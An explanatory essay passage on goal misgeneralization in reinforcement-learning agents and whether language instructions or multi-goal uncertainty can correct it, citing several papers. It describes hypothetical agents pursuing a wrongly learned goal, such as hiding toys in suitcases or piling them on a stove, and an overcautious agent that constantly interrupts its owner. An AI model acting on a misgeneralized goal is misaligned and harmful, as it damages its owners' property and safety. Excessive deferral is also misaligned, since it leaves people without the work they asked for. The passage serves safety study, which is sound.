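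*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using a language model's feedback to counter goal misgeneralization. This approach would have to deal with the language model's mistakes in judging.

I think the benefits of adding language late depend mainly on which goals varied during the agent's training. The CoinRun agent had only one task and no way to receive another. An agent that practised fetching both cups and books, in rooms containing both, had to use its goal code to earn reward, so a translator could later direct it to either one. But if clearing the floor was always part of tidying, and nothing on the floor ever had to stay there, no goal code would have controlled that habit, and English instructions would not change it without further training.

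Better knowledge could even make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting and scoring the results of its actions. If the scores are wrong, better predictions help it pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, if an agent that has learned to clear floors then learns from text what people keep in wardrobes and suitcases, it will find many more places to hide the toys.

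An agent that learns language first can have the same problem, since it also has to learn from actions and rewards that may fit several goals. But language could help with a wrong goal if the agent kept track of more than one possible goal. Shah and colleagues suggest training a system to represent several goals that fit its experience, and to defer to people when those goals would lead to different actions. For example, an agent unsure whether it had learned to tidy rooms or to clear floors could act the same way in most rooms, but on finding a half-packed suitcase, it could ask the owner whether to move it. The researchers warn that such an agent may be too cautious if it acts only when an action fits all its candidate goals, because it would then interrupt the owner constantly. It would also have no reason to ask before piling the toys on the stove if every goal it had kept allowed that.
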